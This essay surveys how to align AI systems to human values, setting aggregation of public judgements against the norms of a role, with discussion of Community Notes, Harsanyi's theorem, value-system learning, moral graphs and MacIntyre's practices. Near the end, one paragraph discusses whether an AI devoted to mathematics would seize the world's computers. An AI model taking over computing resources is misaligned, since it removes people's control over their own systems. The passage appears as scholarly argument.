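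Laprevotte tested this rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It published 69,074 notes that X had also published, left out 22,596 that X had published, and added 35,945 that X had not. Laprevotte compared their quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These ratings were 86.5% helpful for the notes that only X published and 85.8% helpful for those that only the new rule published. Two reasonable rules applied to the same ratings can therefore give the status to tens of thousands of different notes of similar quality.

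The rules differ more in how people could abuse them. If X added the new rule to its existing system, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. The ratings don't show which danger is worse, so the people who run Community Notes would have to decide.

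## Whether to aggregate everyone's judgements or follow the norms of a role

AI developers can collect judgements from the public and look for the best way to combine them. Community Notes, for example, uses an unusual rule to count ordinary contributors' ratings. Or developers can work out what a system's role requires, as one would for a referee or a librarian, and train the system to meet that standard even when most people would choose differently. Courts similarly apply standards that most people have never studied.

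### Who has the right to decide

When a chatbot advises millions of people, those people have some claim to decide how it behaves. A prize jury or an editorial board can't decide for them, because the public never chose its members. A random sample of the public has a better claim, since everyone had the same chance of being picked. This is partly why Coyne ties annotators' authority to representative sampling.

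*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) borrows a distinction from political theory between input and output legitimacy. A process has input legitimacy if people believe it consulted the right people and counted their answers properly, and output legitimacy if its results compare well with those of other processes. Votes easily achieve input legitimacy but provide little detail, while court opinions are detailed but come from an elite.

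The case for a representative sample is strong when the question is how a system should treat the public, such as what it should tell someone who asks about abortion. It is much weaker for questions of skill, since few people would want a random sample to decide whether a proof is valid. It also does little to defend current practice. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that RLHF comparisons usually come from a small group of contractors who follow instructions from an even smaller group of employees.

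A representative sample will also contain few experts. If one adult in a thousand has the training to judge a poetry prize, a random sample of 500 adults has a 61% chance of including no one with that training.

### Who gets left out

Expert bodies have often kept people out for bad reasons. London's Royal Academy of Arts had two women among its founders in 1768 and elected no other woman to full membership until Laura Knight in 1936. A model trained on those elections would have learned to predict that women don't get in. Police records have a similar problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that when developers train predictive policing systems on biased arrest data, the communities most affected have the least power to correct the results.

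This is a good reason not to treat an institution's past decisions as the truth about merit, but a weaker reason to poll everyone instead. The public learned much of its taste from the same museums and schools, so its choices may repeat the exclusion. Majorities also exclude people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that if most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their pooled labels will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving priority to the people such material harms most, who also tend to know more about its effects.

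The Royal Academy's critics also had a better complaint than the unpopularity of its choices. The academy existed to recognise good artists, and painting well doesn't depend on being a man, so by favouring men it was failing by its own standard. Critics could show this without polling the public, and in 1850 a poll might not have helped.

### What institutions are made of

A court plausibly has no mind apart from the minds of its judges and officials. If two societies were the same in everything their members thought and did, including their thoughts about rules and offices, they would surely have the same institutions. So it may seem that whatever a court values must show up in somebody's judgements.

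For preference learning, however, the argument needs the stronger premise that institutional worth shows up in people's comparisons of the items themselves. Suppose Anna and Boris reach the final of a chess championship. Most members of the federation think Anna is the stronger player, but Boris wins and becomes champion. His title does depend on what individuals think, because the members accept the tournament's rules. But that is an attitude towards a procedure, and no number of comparisons between Anna and Boris would reveal it. The doctrinal paradox has already shown that even the judges' own verdicts can leave out what determines a court's decision.

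A developer could also ask people about procedures. She might learn that they accept a tournament's rules, the arbiter's decisions and the federation's right to change both. Their answers would describe the institution well, but they wouldn't give each player's score.

People's answers also depend on the role they are answering in. A juror for a book prize may vote for a novel she didn't enjoy. Her judgement as a juror is in her head, as the argument says it must be, but a developer won't learn it by asking her which book she liked.

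### Preferring to defer

Aggregation can also give weight to expert judgement, because people can prefer to leave a decision to someone who knows more. Patients defer to surgeons, for example, and some readers buy the novel that wins the Prix Goncourt because they trust the jury.

A little deference can change the result. In the example of the two novels, A won 58% of the pooled comparisons. Suppose a share d of the general raters, who supplied 80% of them, would rather adopt the choice of a trained judge picked at random, and that they would otherwise have voted like the rest. Each of them becomes 60 percentage points less likely to choose A, so A's pooled win rate becomes

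0.58 − 0.48 × d

B therefore takes the lead once more than one general rater in six defers.

Ordinary comparisons can't record this preference, because a rater has to pick A or B and will probably go by her own taste. A third button marked "whatever the experts think" would help, but the developer would still need to know which experts the rater meant and on what question she would defer to them. Someone might trust a jury about which novel is the greater achievement but ignore it when choosing a book for the beach. People may also regret deferring, as some buyers of Goncourt winners apparently did.

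Someone who defers to a court also accepts its future rulings, whatever they turn out to be, but a reward model fitted today can at best predict them. To respect that person's preference, the developer would have to give the system each new ruling and make it comply. The public's preferences would then justify following the court, but the system would learn from the rulings themselves what the court requires.

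### Better ways to count

The best-known mathematical argument for aggregation is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever everybody does. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

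U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but giving a trained judge ten times the weight of a general reader would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also assumes that people share the same beliefs, which is false in many of the cases that matter here, since juries and the public often believe different things about the same book.

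Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that real preferences have gaps. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom may prefer neither to the other without regarding them as equally good. A utility function has to give one a higher value or both the same value.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, can still remove some arbitrary effects of how preferences are counted. Halpern and colleagues discuss one that is especially likely with language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer then adds a clumsy paraphrase of B that every rater ranks just below the original. A beats both versions of B 60% of the time. But B beats A 40% of the time and its own paraphrase 100% of the time, for an average of 70%.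 Standard preference learning, which approximates a Borda count, would therefore put B first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not scoring answers. It trains the generator to produce answers that raters would prefer to those of any rival generator. Since A beats both rivals, the method would select A with or without the paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues report that it also gives the best possible welfare guarantee when a developer has limited information about people's preferences. That makes it a better rule for combining comparisons, but it doesn't determine how many of those comparisons should come from trained judges.

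### Three kinds of train passenger

Another way to improve aggregation is to stop combining everyone's judgements into one score. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of named values. A "grounding" defines each value by ranking options on it, such as which of two train routes is more comfortable. A person's "value system" is a set of weights, adding up to 1, for how much each value counts. A society's value system consists of one shared grounding and a small number of value systems, with each person assigned to one.

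For train routes, a group's score for a route is

w(time) × time efficiency + w(cost) × cost efficiency + w(comfort) × comfort

and these scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

The method uses three measures. Coherence is how often the grounding agrees with people's comparisons on a single value. Representativeness is how often a person's assigned value system agrees with her overall choices, averaged across people. Conciseness is how often the two most similar value systems disagree with each other. The method aims to maximise coherence first and then conciseness / (1 − representativeness), which favours a few distinct groups that fit their members well.

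The algorithm assigns each person to the value system that best predicts her choices, refits the value systems and the grounding to the new groups, and repeats. A penalty for mistakes in the grounding grows whenever coherence falls below the best level reached so far. Because this procedure can get stuck, an outer loop maintains several candidate solutions, randomly changes some of them, such as by adding or removing a group, and keeps the better ones.

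Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on 388 people in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. With three groups, the results averaged over ten runs were:

| Group's main concern | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
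| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Suppose one route scores two points higher than another on time efficiency, two points lower on cost efficiency and the same on comfort. By these weights, the time group would choose it in 79% of cases and the cost group in 16%.

The groups seem to reflect real differences between people. The algorithm wasn't given people's reasons for travelling, yet business travellers were 2.4 times as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were almost twice as common in the cost group. But the gain in accuracy was small. Three value systems matched 84.5% of choices and one matched 80.7%, a difference of about a third of a choice per person. More groups will nearly always fit better, and the figures appear to measure fit to the same choices the model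 was trained on. Two groups scored better than three on the team's own ratio, but the team chose three because two hardly improved the fit.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with no named values matched 96.4% of the choices. Some of that accuracy may come from memorised noise, since each person saw different pairs of routes. But the model's internal scores agreed with the comparisons on time, cost and comfort no better than chance. So the model could reproduce people's choices without representing the values the team thought lay behind them.

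The team, rather than the travellers, supplied those values. It assumed that time, cost and comfort guided the choices, and constructed the comparisons for each value from the timetable data. A route counted as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. This is reasonable for trains. With novels, someone would have to judge which of two books is more original, and trained writers and general readers may disagree about that as much as about which book is better. The method assumes a shared grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this may not exist in a multicultural society, and it may also be missing between a jury and its public.

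### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is treating preferences as basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. Values such as beauty, humour and honesty are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for instance, a reader has to compare it with what is already known in the field. Two people may choose the same book, one for its unreliable narrator and the other because it is short, but they would probably disagree about the next one.

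People construct preferences from such reasons, often on the spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. They still accept reward models, which give a single score, for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as travel planning. The Swiss train data therefore can't settle their dispute with supporters of aggregation, because both sides would expect preference learning to work there.

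They also argue that a rater who answers "Which response follows the instructions better?" is judging the responses by a standard that suits an assistant, not reporting what she wants for herself. On this view, RLHF already teaches systems the norms of a role, and raters' comparisons are evidence about those norms. This matters when something irrelevant sways raters, as neat handwriting might sway examiners. A developer who aims to satisfy the raters' preferences should reward the irrelevant feature, while one who aims at the standard should try to correct for it.

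A system should therefore follow the norms that suit its role. An assistant that recommends holiday reading could score novel A above novel B, and a system that sorts entries for a literary prize could score B above A. These scores don't conflict, because they serve different purposes. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal instead of a score. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, cares about her values as well as her immediate requests, and won't help her harm other people.

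Under one proposal, the people affected by a system would negotiate its norms, and each of them should receive a justification that they couldn't reasonably reject. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Aggregating their answers would permit such a model, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto.

People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a developer could use the norms people would hypothetically agree to, or that each group could run its own system where this does little harm to others. Separate systems work well for matters of taste, as Krea's generator shows. Relying on hypothetical agreement is riskier, because whoever simulates the negotiation has a lot of influence over its result.

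Negotiation also suits some norms better than others. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians can bargain over the rules a self-driving car should follow. Mathematicians and taxpayers can bargain over how much money mathematics gets, but not over which proofs are elegant. Standards of excellence mostly come from people doing the work over a long time, and the proposal includes little detail on how negotiators should take these standards into account.

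### Giving a value some structure

Norms can still be vague after they are written down. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot instructed to "be helpful" could follow that instruction by providing the answers, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the concepts without giving the answers.

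Their alternative is what they call thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- A value must have the right subject, for example by being part of living well and not merely a means to something else.
- It must have a connection to real life, such as a community that accepts it or a moral problem that someone has faced.
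- It must serve a purpose, such as helping people with different interests to live together.
- It must improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting an omission or showing how to balance two values that conflict.

The main worked example is the "values card" that Klingefjord and colleagues designed, which represents a value as a list of things a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her. "Honesty" becomes several cards. In Epistemic Humility, a person attends to the limits of her methods and the boundary between fact and speculation. In Honest Exchange, she attends to how the other person might misunderstand her. In Embodied Authenticity, she attends to whether her words feel true to herself.

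The cards can also bring people closer together. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview people about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to, they mentioned chances for her to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Someone who supports abortion rights could accept that as worth considering.

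A prize jury's idea of originality might be put on a card in the same way, and a developer would learn more from it than from a list of past winners. But people can't always say what they attend to, which may be why experts' written criteria didn't help in Lin and colleagues' study. And because the chatbot writes the cards, people may be approving its wording more than expressing their own values. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for unstructured text, and a fixed format reduces it only partly. They also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

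### Can the experts emerge by themselves?

Cards alone don't show which value should guide an answer, so Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants to compare them. One value counts as wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first makes clear what was important about the second. Each judgement becomes an arrow from the less wise value's card to the wiser one's, and the arrows form a "moral graph", which is used to identify the wisest values.

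Klingefjord and colleagues designed this as an alternative to averaging, which they think would mean "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't put their own value first. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked at the top, although nobody had told the participants who the experts were. On the abortion question, these included values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves.

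So people can defer to expertise without naming an authority, at least when they can recognise it on a card. A woman who has faced the decision can explain in a sentence what mattered to her, and others can see the point. But the novices in Jones and Alcock's calculus study would probably have judged cards about mathematical understanding no better than they judged the answers. The method also can't draw on expertise that nobody in the sample has, which is likely to be a problem in specialised fields.

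The process also depends on aggregation. Participants disagree about which value is wiser, so someone must choose a rule for combining their arrows. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that the written constitutions some developers use to train chatbots are produced by combining people's preferences about principles. Counting wiser-than judgements may well be better than counting votes for answers, because participants are asked for reasons. But the 89% figures show that participants accepted the result, not that it was wise, and Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work.

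### Chess and the chess club

If expertise has to come from an established field, a developer needs to know which part of the field to follow. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguishes practices from institutions. Practices, such as chess, physics and medicine, are complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards can gain "internal goods" that only the practice offers, such as the particular kind of analysis and imagination that chess demands. Institutions, such as chess clubs, laboratories and hospitals, deal in "external goods" like money, power and status, which people can also get in other ways.

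A practice usually needs an institution, since even a chess club must have rules, a committee and subscriptions. But the institution can corrupt the practice. In a passage quoted in ProPEL Matters' *macintyre on practices and education* (2015), MacIntyre writes that a practice's ideals are "always vulnerable to the acquisitiveness of the institution". He thought practices could resist this corruption only if their members had virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness.

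This is a problem for anyone who trains a model on the traces that institutions produce. Gong and colleagues' journal tiers, for example, reflect what advances a career as well as what advances management research. A model trained on such labels learns both, and it lacks the virtues that MacIntyre relied on to keep the two separate.

An AI should follow the institution when asked about a status and the practice when asked about merit. An assistant that tells a client what she owes must accept the court's ruling, however badly the judges reasoned. The same assistant could help draft an appeal arguing that the court had misread the law. Similarly, a system that compares two novels needn't prefer the one that won a prize.

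It is hard to find out what the practice requires when the institution is an unreliable guide. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that AI systems should align their actions with practices instead of pursuing goals. Its main example is mathematics. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. For example, an elegant proof may suggest a stronger theorem, which may lead to a clearer definition. According to the essay, this is partly why mathematical excellence is a real standard and not an arbitrary list of criteria.

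That suggests telling excellence from mere prestige by whether a piece of work helped others do good work. Citation counts are a crude measure of this, but they also reflect fashion, and somebody still has to judge whether the later work was good. In mathematics, proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem is true, though not that it is interesting. Poetry has no such check, and the people best placed to judge it mostly learned how from schools, magazines and prizes.

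The essay also considers whether an AI devoted to mathematics would seize the world's computers to do more of it. It suggests that a system committed to the practice of mathematics would have no reason to, because taking over computers isn't part of that practice. It acknowledges that the boundaries are not always clear, and proposes giving maintenance and fundraising to a separate "support practice" with its own standards. In MacIntyre's terms, these tasks are the work of an institution. An AI that follows a practice such as mathematics will therefore still need norms from outside it for dealing with money and power.

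### Who certifies the norms?

A system that follows the norms of a literary judge needs someone to define those norms. If the developer decides, the system extends the developer's views. If a professional body decides, the system may repeat that body's exclusions. If the public votes, the developer is again aggregating individual judgements. Supporters of role-based norms haven't shown how to avoid all three problems.

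The regress does stop in practice. Hart's rule of recognition rests only on the practice of officials. Similarly, geography examiners need no further body to certify their standard, as long as they all accept the syllabus and use it to correct each other. A developer can rely on such a standard where one exists. But critics of contemporary fiction disagree about the basic criteria, so certifying one set of norms would mean taking sides.

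LaCroix argues that no technical design can settle such questions, because a system may serve one group well and another badly. Institutions instead have to keep asking, as circumstances change, whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what drawbacks. For a system that screens manuscripts, the publisher might disclose who set the criteria, let rejected authors appeal to a human editor, and give authors a say when it revises the criteria. Authors could then show that the system was breaking its own standard, as the Royal Academy's critics could, but they wouldn't vote on which manuscripts were good.

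Under this division of labour, practitioners would supply the standard of merit, and a wider public would decide where to use the system, what harms to forbid and how people could challenge it. A majority's dislike of difficult novels would not count as a finding about their quality, nor would a jury get to decide what everyone's chatbot recommends because of its expertise in novels. Some conflicts would remain, since the choice of practitioners affects who succeeds, and outsiders have a legitimate interest in that choice.

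An experiment could test how much of a practice's standard the public can identify without expert help. Researchers could train one reward model on examiners' comparisons of geography essays. They could train a second on comparisons by a representative sample of adults who had the option to defer, and a third on essays scored by whichever criteria the same adults judged wisest. A fresh panel of examiners would then rank new essays, and the students' results on other geography tests would provide a check on the examiners. If the third model performed nearly as well as the first, developers could rely less on official experts, at least in subjects with a syllabus. If it rewarded length and neatness, developers would have to name the authority whose standard they use and defend that choice.
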